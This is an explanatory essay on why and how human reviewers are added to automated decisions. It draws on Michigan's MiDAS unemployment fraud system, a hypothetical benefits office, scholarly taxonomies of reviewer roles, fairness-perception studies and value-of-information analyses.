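# What humans add to automated decisions: justifying human review steps

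## What is a human review step, and where does it sit in an automated decision?

A human review step is a point in an automated process at which a person, the reviewer, may or must examine an output before or after it takes effect. A loan officer who looks over a computer's refusal performs one, and so does an engineer who approves a command before an AI agent runs it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report that more than forty US government policies require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. They also criticize regulators for often adding a person without making sure that person can do the job. It can then be hard to establish whether the person improved the decisions, even with more than 60,000 case files, as in Michigan.

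### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for benefit fraud, decide who had committed it and collect the money. It ran on fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees. A 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes the steps. When an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days (14 for people who used paper mail), MiDAS made a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same if the claimant ticked certain multiple-choice options, even if they also wrote that the mistake was innocent. The software could not assess intent. If nobody appealed within 30 days, it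 demanded repayment plus a penalty, and the next step was to take money from tax refunds and wages. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, was billed $7,095 for benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

People were involved in some of these cases, but not most. Undark reported in *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* that, at about the time it introduced the system, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate fraud. The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015 and then reviewed its old cases. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported that it had reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator.

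*State review* (Michigan Public, 2016) reported that 93% of the findings were wrong, and the Associated Press (2017) compared that figure with an error rate of roughly 44% for cases with some staff involvement. But the 93% comes from an early batch of just over 20,000 computer-only cases. The agency produced both counts itself, rather than an outside auditor.

The 41-point gap between the two error rates, 85 and 44 percent, doesn't measure what the investigators contributed, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. The agency's account gives no rule for which cases went to them. According to the court record, staff opened some files because a former employer had protested the claim, and others to type in old handwritten answers. Cases like these may well have differed from the ones the computer handled alone, for example in how many claimants had never seen the questionnaire. The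 two groups could therefore have had different error rates even if no investigator had reviewed any cases.

The count also leaves out flags that investigators reviewed and dismissed, and those dismissals may have been their best work. It covers only people who received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. A dismissed flag led to no penalty, so the agency had nothing to re-examine in 2017.

The published figure of 44% could result from a review that caught most mistakes or one that caught none. Suppose investigators received 1,000 flags, of which 850 were wrong, and let all 150 correct ones stand. For 44% of the surviving findings to be wrong, they must have dismissed about 730 of the 850 mistakes. But if only 440 of the 1,000 flags were wrong to begin with, the investigators could have approved every flag and the figure would still be 44%.

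According to the agency, most of the reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, an interim release from May 2017, breaks down the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who drew benefits in January and found work in March seemed to have been earning all along. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so some reversals mean only that fraud was unproven, not that the person was innocent.

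Those wage cases are probably better evidence of the investigators' position than the headline rate is. An investigator who applied the averaging rule correctly would have reproduced the computer's mistake, and the court found that staff who made fraud determinations used the same logic trees as the software. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator could have done the first time.

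Michigan has since passed a statute that forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Claimants won a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's science and technology policy programme (STPP, 2024). In a separate suit, an appeals court ruled in 2023 for two agency supervisors, holding that the remaining claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). In November 2026 the agency replaced its 14-year-old benefits system with a platform called MiUI. State leaders want it to automate standard procedures so that staff can give more attention to complex claims (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*).

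### A benefits office, and some terms

An imaginary agency pays benefits on 10,000 open claims. Each month a model scores every claim and flags 1,000 for suspension because the claimant looks ineligible. Caseworkers review the flags, and can read the file and phone the claimant before deciding whether to suspend payments. Of the 1,000 flags, 200 are wrong, but nobody at the agency knows which.

| Term | Meaning | In the benefits office |
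| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | An output that proposes an action but does not carry it out | The model flags a claim for suspension |
| Decision | The choice that takes effect for the person concerned | The payments stop, or they continue |
| Override | A reviewer's decision that departs from what the system recommended | A caseworker keeps paying a flagged claim |
| Catch rate | The share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects | Caseworkers dismiss 120 of the 200 wrong flags: 60% |
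| False override rate | The share of the system's right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes | Caseworkers dismiss 40 of the 800 right flags: 5% |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking | A caseworker confirms a flag without opening the payslip that contradicts it |
| Selective labels | The problem that a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, so the result of the other choice stays unknown | If payments continue, a later check may reveal an overpayment; if they stop, nobody learns whether the next one would have been improper |

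With these numbers the caseworkers do some good. Without them, 200 flagged claims would end in the wrong decision. With them, 120 do: the 80 mistakes they missed plus the 40 they introduced. (All of this concerns flagged claims only. If the model overlooks an ineligible claimant, no caseworker ever sees the file.)

The caseworkers made 160 overrides in total, but that number alone is almost useless for judging whether their review helped. If 40 of the overrides had corrected mistakes and 120 had replaced good recommendations with bad decisions, the office would have had 280 wrong decisions, more than with no reviewers at all. A low count is also hard to interpret. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, describes an automated rating system for veterans' disability benefits in which staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings. The system set benefits significantly higher than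 a human rater would have, so the low override rate looks more like reluctance to question the computer than a sign that the ratings were accurate.

Office rules can also raise or lower the number of overrides. Before Michigan built MiDAS, the consulting firm CSG proposed that the software recommend a decision and an examiner review it. Examiners would have had to send the case to a manager for approval only if they disagreed with the software, so every override would have taken extra work, whatever its merits.

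### From the Fitts list to levels of automation

People have tried to divide work sensibly between humans and machines since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, in a report on air traffic control, listed what each does better. They judged people better at noticing faint signals, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines better at speed, force, repetition and computation. The list was later nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and Crootof and colleagues named a trap after it, in which a policymaker sees that an algorithm does something badly, adds a person to compensate, and overlooks the new failures that the pairing creates. One of their examples is Tesla's Autopilot, which in sixteen known cases switched off less than a second before a crash, leaving the driver in charge with no time to act. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge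 had described the underlying difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Automation takes away the routine work and leaves people with the hard tasks, which they now practise less. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had proposed a scale of automation in 1978, ranging from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone.

### Gates and vetoes

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think that this kind of scale hides an important difference. In a version from 2000, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", while at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Level 6 is only one step higher in machine authority, but Baum and Laux think it gives the person a different kind of causal role.

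Their test is counterfactual: take the person away and see whether the process still produces a decision that takes effect. If it never does, the person's contribution is necessary for every output, and the review step is an approval gate. If the process carries on by itself but the person could have stopped or changed the result, the person holds a veto. (Baum and Laux call these positions "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Other writers use the phrases differently; for Crootof and colleagues, anyone who can intervene in an individual decision is in the loop.)

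The choice between a gate and a veto determines which errors an agency makes when caseworkers can't review every flag. Suppose a short-staffed benefits office reviews only 600 of the month's 1,000 flags, and the usual one in five of the remaining 400 is a mistake. Under a gate, none of those 400 suspensions happens, so 80 people rightly keep their money and 320 keep money they should not have. Under a veto, all 400 suspensions go through, and 80 people lose their benefits by mistake without review.

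A mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become. A caseworker who has clicked "approve" on the last thousand flags without reading them is still a gate, because no suspension would take effect without the click. Baum and Laux mean this only as a claim about causes. They say explicitly that such a person provides no meaningful oversight, and that someone with a veto who is willing and able to use it may protect people better. They also defend the person who watches and rightly does nothing. Under a veto, that restraint makes no causal difference to the output in question, but it means a bad output would have met with resistance.

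The reviewer's causal position also doesn't settle how they arrive at a judgement. Baum and Laux contrast a judge, who weighs a risk score alongside separate knowledge of the case, with a surgeon, who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display. Both are gates, but the surgeon could not have formed the same judgement without the machine and so is poorly placed to notice when it is wrong.

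### When the correction comes

Baum and Laux distinguish three timings for correction from outside the process. In live correction, a person can step in before a particular output takes effect, as when a caseworker cancels a suspension ahead of payday. Correction still counts as live, with a delay, if the office holds its suspensions for a week and releases them only after someone has looked through the batch.

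Periodic correction reviews past decisions to improve future ones. For example, a supervisor reads a sample of last month's suspensions, notices that seasonal workers are often among the mistakes, and has the model adjusted. Correction set in advance consists of limits that someone sets before the system runs, such as a rule that the model may never flag a claimant who is in hospital. Such a limit counts as correction, rather than just design, only if people can revise it after seeing how the system behaves.

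In this scheme, only live correction can change the outcome of an individual case. Michigan's refunds don't fit the scheme well, because the agency reversed individual findings years after they had taken effect. Those reversals gave people their money back, as well as providing lessons for future decisions. Appeals raise the same difficulty.

All these labels depend on where the decision begins and ends. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is a gate for the lane change, has a veto over the route, and can at most adjust the sensitivity of the braking beforehand. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, which has a human operator only if its task includes choosing the floor as well as travelling to it.

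In a Michigan lawsuit, two companies that had worked on MiDAS argued that human examiners, not the software, had decided the cases of at least four of the five people suing them. The case files did not clearly support this. Hyon Pak had answered his questionnaires by hand in 2012, so a staff member had to enter the answers and open the cases before anything else could happen. About four hours later, an automatic step recorded as "batch" moved them from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed". In Kristen Mendyk's file, "batch" steps took the cases through their final stages within seconds, some time between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., although an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings. The judge let the claims go ahead without settling who had decided what. Employees and software had applied the same logic trees, which allowed only one answer for a claimant who had not returned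 the questionnaire.

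## What can a reviewer be there to do?

A Michigan examiner who followed the same logic trees as the software was badly placed to correct its fraud findings, but could have explained the accusation to the claimant or delayed the penalty until somebody had spoken to them. Whether such a reviewer is useful depends on what the agency wanted from them. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely say what that person is for. They give nine examples of roles the person might play, and one reviewer often plays several at once.

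### Nine roles

Most of the examples below come from Crootof and colleagues, who divide the first role, correction, into three kinds. They give no tests for whether a reviewer is fulfilling a role, so the observations in the third column are suggestions.

| Role | Example | What would show it | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective: error | An examiner checks a fraud finding against wage records | The examiner reverses most wrong findings and few right ones | Judgement |
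| Corrective: situation | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses them | Overrides occur where the system lacked a relevant fact, and they turn out to be right | Judgement |
| Corrective: bias | An officer verifies facial recognition matches, which are less accurate for Black women than for white men | The gap in error rates between groups is smaller after review than before | Judgement |
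| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive | In unannounced drills, the pilot regains control in time | Judgement |
| Justificatory | An official explains to an applicant how the system reached its result | The applicant can repeat the reason, and it matches what the system used | Accountability |
| Dignitary | A judge, not a program, passes sentence | Defendants get to speak to the judge and report respectful treatment | Neither |
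| Accountability | A doctor has the final say on a software recommendation and answers for the treatment | The doctor had the power, information and time to decide otherwise | Accountability |
| Stand-in | An agency adds a reviewer to show that it has done something about the risks of automation | The agency can point to the reviewer when someone asks | Neither |
| Friction | A person must approve each trade in a high-frequency trading system | Trading slows down | Neither |
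| "Warm body" | A driver stays in an automated truck so that truckers keep their jobs | The job still exists | Neither |
| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software and translates the result | Clients make fewer mistakes than when they use the software themselves | Neither |

The last column isn't part of their scheme. In a judgement role, the person is there to improve decisions by adding information, reasoning or values. In an accountability role, the person is there to explain the decision and bear its consequences. This is broader than Crootof and colleagues' accountability role, which covers responsibility and liability. They put explanation under the justificatory role.

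Two of the placements are debatable. Resilience counts as a judgement role because the pilot has to recognise that something is wrong and work out what to do, though pressing an emergency stop may take little thought. The placement of the dignitary role depends on what one thinks dignity requires. Crootof and colleagues describe a strong view that a decision is more humane simply because a human made it. On a weaker view, the person protects dignity by taking account of individual circumstances or by giving the affected person a chance to object. In that case the reviewer is doing one of the other jobs, and the tests for that job apply.

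The roles also call for different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains a decision needs to know how the system reached it but doesn't need any power over it. Crootof and colleagues suggest that if an organisation only wants somebody to blame, a person with no power may be enough.

A reviewer can succeed in one role and fail in another. Suppose the caseworkers in the imaginary benefits office phone all 1,000 flagged claimants, explain which wage record triggered the flag, sign the suspension letters with their own names, and confirm every flag. They have explained the decisions well, but they haven't corrected any of the 200 mistakes.

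Now suppose they make the same 160 overrides as in the original example, but record no reasons and send an unsigned form letter. The office gets more decisions right, but 840 people lose their payments without learning why. Eighty of them should have kept their money, and those eighty have the most to gain from an explanation, because a claimant who knows that the problem is a wage record from March can send in the payslip that shows the record is wrong.

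Organisations don't always name the role they care about. Crootof and colleagues point out that professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that someone must be there to catch errors. Sometimes a reviewer serves both aims, protecting jobs and catching errors. But if the stated purpose is catching errors, a better algorithm might do that for less money and remove the mistakes that the reviewer introduces. A legislature that wants to protect truckers' jobs can weigh that aim against more accidents and higher shipping costs only if somebody admits that protecting jobs is the aim.

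### Why lists of strengths mislead

The Fitts list lists the abilities of people and machines separately, as if they stayed the same when the two work together. Policymakers who rely on this assumption fall into the trap that Crootof and colleagues named after the list.

They give the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. A new navigation system had been error-prone, so the captain ran it in manual mode. This was a sensible choice by the logic of the list, because the machine was unreliable and people are good at improvising. But the captain didn't know that manual mode also removed several safeguards and let helmsmen at different stations transfer the steering without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither of the two helmsmen noticed. The ship turned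 unexpectedly, and the crew believed they couldn't steer it.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant uncovered the reactor core while responding to an instrument that showed an open valve as closed. They had no gauge that showed whether water still covered the core. An investigator who looked only at the operators' errors or only at the mechanical fault would not have explained why the operators' attempt to deal with the fault made it worse.

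A human and a program together can also do better than either alone. For at least some time, teams of a human and a chess program beat both humans and programs playing alone. A designer can't tell which of these results to expect just from how good each is separately.

A reviewer's values can also cause problems, even when the reviewer is competent and the display is clear. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider an employment service in which an algorithm predicts each jobseeker's chances of finding work and recommends who should get training. Policymakers choose the algorithm to serve a social goal, and a caseworker makes the final decision about each person. If the goal is to encourage certain groups to improve their qualifications, a caseworker who gives places to whoever is most likely to find work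 may defeat it while believing they are serving it.

Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that this can matter even if caseworkers may change only a small, fixed share of the recommendations. In some cases, policymakers who ignore what caseworkers will do choose the wrong algorithm for their own goals. A simulation on a standard machine learning dataset also showed a significant effect from a limited number of changes. The proof shows only that such cases exist, and the simulation result may not hold in a job centre. Still, the proof means that "adding human values" is an incomplete description of a judgement role. Caseworkers also need to know whose values to apply, and those in different regions need to apply the same ones.

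### Does anyone have a right to a human decision?

Even if the benefits model made fewer mistakes alone than with caseworkers, several writers think a claimant would have good reason to insist on a person.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends what he calls individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. Statistical models generalise from earlier cases by design, so making them more accurate would not answer the objection. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly contrasts the law's careful evaluation of a particular person with predictions whose authority comes from patterns in a population. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, applies the point to criminal punishment. Negative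 retributivism holds that the state may never punish people more than they deserve, and Sabera argues that punishing people on the basis of predictions violates this principle, however fair or accurate the tool is.

Others justify human review by appealing to dignity. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, fears that officials will judge a person's "data shadow", the image of them held in records, instead of the actual person.

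Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects a general right to a human decision. He thinks those who defend it on grounds of dignity assume, without showing, that human decisions respect dignity better. A welfare applicant who goes before an official may have a stranger pick over their failings, decide in a hurry and perhaps take a dislike to them. An automated decision could be less humiliating because nobody would be judging them. This objection seems right against the strong view of dignity, which holds that any human decision is better than any automated one. That is hard to believe when the official is rushed and contemptuous.

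On individual treatment, Huq replies that a machine can use evidence about the particular person, and a human can rely on crude generalisations. But he accepts that the kind of evidence sometimes matters, and borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have believed something different and the owner would not. Penalties based on evidence like the owner's don't deter anyone, because behaving well doesn't change the evidence. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's, and that governments mostly use machine learning to predict, not to establish what somebody did.

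Michigan's fraud findings fall on the wrong side of that line. Intentional fraud is a claim about the past, and MiDAS made the same finding about a dishonest claimant and an honest one who had never seen the questionnaire. A person who faces a penalty that honesty could not have prevented also has a grievance of their own, separate from the state's. But that grievance is about the evidence, and a program that took account of claimants' written explanations might have resolved much of it without a human examiner.

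The argument for a hearing is that affected people know things about their own cases. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error, and the mistake came to light only when one person looked into it. Huq answers that a single error doesn't prove that someone was wronged, since even criminal trials tolerate some mistaken convictions. In his view, Taylor could fairly demand a sound system. Reviewers cost money that an agency could spend on testing the algorithm, and he expects them to add more mistakes than they remove.

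That last step is a prediction about reviewers, which an agency can check. Reviewers in the imaginary benefits office remove more mistakes than they add, so Huq's reply would fail there unless spending the same money on testing would have done better. Testing also mainly helps future applicants, but Taylor needed somewhere to live. But it was safer in 2020 than it is now to assume that only a person could have heard her out, since a language model can now read an applicant's letter and ask follow-up questions.

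Huq observes that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that an algorithm's designers do have reasons, which they settle before anyone applies. But those are reasons for a general rule, so they may explain why the benefits model takes account of irregular wages without telling a claimant which wage record was wrong. A second program might supply that information, as Huq also suggests, so the claimant's need for a reason doesn't by itself require a human to give it.

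Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would require of the tool, which is much of what a claimant would want to know. He also limits the proposal to high-volume decisions with enough historical data to support predictions, and excludes decisions with an ethical component, which would seem to include deciding whether somebody meant to deceive an agency and how severely to penalise them.

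Binns identifies two difficulties for human judgement. It has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, which do involve comparing cases, and an organisation may apply it unevenly. If the short-staffed benefits office reviews 600 of its 1,000 flags, whoever sorts the queue decides which 400 claimants get no individual justice.

### What if the reviewer never changes an outcome?

A caseworker might confirm every flag for a year because they checked the files and the flags were all correct, or because they never opened a file. Baum and Laux count careful restraint, but not routine approval, as part of oversight. The override count is zero in both cases. A supervisor could tell the two apart by placing seeded cases, which have a known right answer, among the real ones, since a caseworker who also confirms ten planted mistakes hasn't been checking the files.

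Even a reviewer who can't change the decision can be useful in ways the override rate wouldn't measure. They can tell a claimant what the record contains, help with the appeal form, or pass a complaint to someone with more authority. If the suspension has to wait a week for their signature, the claimant has a week to find a payslip.

The stand-in role can also go badly. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only answer complaints with "that's all the computer will let me do". The clerk gives the public someone to be angry with and nothing else. Green (2021) argues that human oversight of this sort lets agencies and vendors shirk accountability for the harm their algorithms cause. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the oversight they propose works, and win democratic approval before adopting it. A stand-in would struggle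 to meet that standard, since the role consists of being present.

### Do people find human review fairer?

People seem to prefer some human involvement, but only slightly. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, the fairness of procedures for directing police patrols, admitting pupils to schools and placing refugees. Each participant read about the same level of human involvement in all three settings and did not learn the outcome of any case.

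| Procedure | Average fairness rating |
| --- | --- |
| A human always makes their own analysis, with a computer's assessment alongside | 5.20 |
| A human decides alone | 4.89 |
| A human has the final say but usually relies on the computer | 4.84 |
| A computer decides and nobody can override it | 4.64 |

Participants rated the first procedure significantly higher than the other three, and the last significantly lower. Their ratings of the middle two, a reviewer who usually goes along with the computer and a human working alone, were statistically indistinguishable. An agency could take this as encouragement to hire a reviewer just for appearance.

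Part of the preference is about accuracy. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants how accurate they expected each procedure to be. Those expectations largely explained the combined procedure's lead, but explained little of the dislike of full automation. The remaining dislike is some evidence that human involvement has value even when it doesn't improve decisions, but it amounts to about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The participants were online workers reading short descriptions, with nothing at stake.

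The earlier studies they summarise had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2022) found that people considered a human judge fairer than an algorithmic one, but Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that students considered an algorithm fairer than a human admissions committee. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021), Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had too few Black officers. This fits Huq's point about dignity, in that how people feel about a human decision depends on who they expect to make it.

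The chance to challenge a decision may matter more for perceived fairness than the presence of a reviewer. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied explanations, human oversight and contestability (the ability to dispute the result). Contestability made the procedure seem fairer, but they found no evidence that human oversight did. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) takes this to suggest that merely having an overseer may not be enough.

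Disputing a decision often means asking a person to look at it again. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions, found that few addressed whether complaints procedures designed to catch human errors would work for algorithmic errors. A reviewer on appeal may be unable to tell how the system used the information it was given.

Mireia Yurrita and co-authors asked 21 people who had rented out their homes what they would want from human intervention in an algorithmic decision. They wanted help making sense of the decision, support in contesting it, and responsibility for it to be attributed appropriately. A caseworker who can't change anything could still provide the first two, but putting that caseworker's name on the decision would mislead claimants about who was responsible.

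## What can a reviewer know that the system does not?

A reviewer in a judgement role can improve decisions only by adding something the system's output doesn't contain. The simplest thing to add is a fact. Suppose the benefits model flags a claim because a wage record shows earnings in March. The caseworker phones the claimant and learns that the employer paid in March for work done in January, before the claim began.

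A caseworker can also draw a better conclusion than the model from the same facts. If a file lists "J. Smith Ltd" and "John Smith Limited" as separate employers, the model may count one wage twice, but a caseworker may realise that they are the same firm.

Sometimes the reviewer notices that a case is unlike anything in the system's training data. Suppose a payroll company changes its file format, and the model starts to treat annual salaries as monthly ones. A caseworker who sees fifty flags from that company in one morning knows not to rely on the scores, even without knowing which claimants are eligible.

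The reviewer may also care about something the system's target leaves out. The benefits model predicts whether a claimant is ineligible, but doesn't account for what a wrongful suspension would do to them. A caseworker might want stronger evidence before stopping payments to a family with small children. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* that doctors similarly weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients.

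If the agency later finds out who was eligible, it can check whether new facts and better readings led caseworkers to the right answer. Unfamiliar cases are harder to check because they are rare. A caseworker who stops one bad batch of flags in three years may do more good that way than with all their other overrides, but nobody can calculate a success rate from one event. Outcomes can't settle value judgements. The agency might learn that extra caution spared 10 families a wrongful suspension and led to 30 overpayments, but it would still have to judge whether that was an acceptable trade-off.

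### How a worse forecaster can still help

It is tempting to test a reviewer's knowledge by asking who forecasts better, the person or the system. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a simple example to show why this doesn't work. The outcome is

Y = X + U + noise

where X is in the records and U is something that only a person can observe, such as what a patient says in conversation. X, U and the noise are independent and average zero. The algorithm receives only X, so its best forecast is X. The expert observes both X and U but uses them crudely, registering only whether each is positive (+1) or negative (−1). The expert adds up the two signs, and some inconsistency of their own creeps in as a second noise term.

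In the simulation, X is spread evenly between −2 and 2, U between −1 and 1, and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The table gives the average squared error of several forecasts. Alur and colleagues report the figures for the algorithm, the expert and the rescaled expert, and the others follow from the same assumptions.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Zero every time | 2.67 |
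| The expert | 2.67 |
| The expert, after the best linear rescaling | 1.92 |
| An equal average of expert and algorithm | 1.42 |
| The algorithm | 1.33 |
| The algorithm, plus a quarter of what is left of the expert's forecast after subtracting the sign of X | 1.21 |
| Perfect use of both X and U | 1.00 |

The expert does no better than always forecasting zero. The expert's error is 2.67, of which 1 comes from unpredictable noise, 1 from the expert's inconsistency, and the rest from reducing X and U to their signs. The algorithm's error is half the expert's. But the expert's forecast depends on U, which the algorithm lacks, and a suitable combination of the two forecasts is more accurate than the algorithm's alone.

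A second expert ignores U and uses only the sign of X. This expert's average squared error is also 2.67, so comparing the two experts' accuracy cannot show that only the first has something to add.

In this example, an office that always replaced the algorithm's forecast with the expert's would double its error, so the example doesn't justify giving the expert the final say. Averaging the two forecasts also produces slightly more error than using the algorithm alone. The expert's information improves the forecast only if someone finds a good way to extract it.

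Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern among 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates a patient's risk using nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them. A patient's electronic record may not mention them either, but a doctor can ask the patient whether they take them.

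A statistical test gave strong evidence that the doctors could distinguish between patients who were identical on all nine characteristics, so they must have been using other information. Even so, the score looks at least as good as the doctors overall. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it, and their decisions were correct 55% of the time. Admitting everybody with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%.

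The doctors' low accuracy also reflects their values. The most accurate cut-off, admitting only patients with a score above 7, would have been correct 79% of the time but would have sent home 27% of those who needed hospital care. A doctor who rejects that cut-off may understand the score perfectly well but think that a missed bleed is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital.

### What is a phone call worth?

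Statisticians and economists measure information by what it would be worth to somebody who used it perfectly. This ideal decision-maker knows how often each outcome follows each piece of evidence, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. The value of a piece of information is the gain in expected payoff from having it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define it equivalently as the largest possible cut in expected loss:

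value of S = (lowest expected loss without S) − (lowest expected loss with S)

The value can't be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can always ignore S.

Suppose the benefits office has 100 claims, each with a 30% chance of being fraudulent, and that paying a fraudulent claim is as bad as stopping an honest one. Paying every claim would lead to 30 mistakes on average, and stopping every claim would lead to 70, so without more information the office should pay them all. A caseworker then phones the claimants and uses the calls to separate the claims into two groups.

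| After the call | Claims | Fraudulent | Best action | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story doesn't add up | 25 | 20 | Stop | 5 (honest claims stopped) |
| Story is convincing | 75 | 10 | Pay | 10 (fraudulent claims paid) |

The 100 calls reduce the total cost from 30 to 15. They are worth making if a wrong decision costs the office more than about seven times as much as a call.

Information can be accurate and still have no value. If the calls had instead produced two groups of 50, with fraud rates of 40% and 20%, the office would know more but should still pay everyone, and the cost would still be 30. But if paying a fraudulent claim cost 2 instead of 1, the office should stop payments to the riskier group, and the same calls would be worth 10. An agency therefore can't work out what a reviewer's information is worth until it has decided how bad each kind of mistake is.

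A reviewer who only rereads the inputs the model has already used may carefully sort the claims into "suspicious" and "fine" piles that both still have a 30% fraud rate. The review has then added nothing, because the best decision is the same as before. Acting on the sorting would do harm, since stopping 25 claims from a pile with a 30% fraud rate would raise the expected cost from 30 to 40.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a general version of this in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. An ideal decision-maker gains nothing from anything computed purely from inputs they already have, including the model's own prediction. But real models miss things. If the model failed to notice that two employers were the same firm, a reviewer who notices can add value by splitting the claims into groups with different fraud rates. An improved model could do this without any new data, but it could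 not learn from the file what the claimant would say on the phone.

The office should also care about what the call adds to the model, rather than what it is worth alone. If the model had already picked out the same 25 claims, the calls would add nothing, although they would be worth 15 to an office without a model. Amin and colleagues call this added amount the marginal value. They calculate it for AI advice given to a person, but the same subtraction works for what a person adds to a model.

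The marginal value of a reviewer's information can also exceed its value alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a rare disease where neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's analysis is enough to justify treatment. Each would be worth nothing alone, but together they could justify treating the patient. Similarly, the caseworker's knowledge of the payroll company's new file format doesn't help identify who is eligible, but it changes what the office should do with the scores.

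People often misjudge how much their information overlaps with the system's. For example, a caseworker might become suspicious of a claim after reading a wage record, then feel confirmed when the model flags it, even though the flag came from the same record. Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of people who make this mistake. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI's advice leaves them worse off than deciding alone. When the overlap is large, either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the person with AI advice. These theoretical results assume that people never learn to correct for the overlap.

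### How much of the available information do people use?

Guo and colleagues showed how an organisation can estimate the value of information from its own cases. The organisation needs the system's predictions, decisions that people made without seeing those predictions, and the outcomes. An analyst trains one statistical model to predict the outcome from the system's predictions alone, and another from the predictions and the human decisions together. The analyst then calculates the payoff that an ideal decision-maker would get using each model. The difference between the two payoffs is the complementary information in the human decisions.

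The method assumes that any information people use will show up in their decisions. By this measure, a caseworker who suspects a flag is wrong but confirms it anyway contributes nothing, which seems right if the caseworker's role is to exercise judgement.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays, comparing radiologists' written reports with five image models. They used blood tests to establish which patients had heart problems. Every model added at least 20% of the total available information to what was in the reports, and the reports added some information to every model. The comparison probably understates what the radiologists knew, because a program had reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain".

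In a second example, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then after seeing an AI's prediction. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, and the people's first judgements contained about 15%. Their judgements after seeing the predictions contained 30%, less than half of what they would have contained if people had copied the AI.

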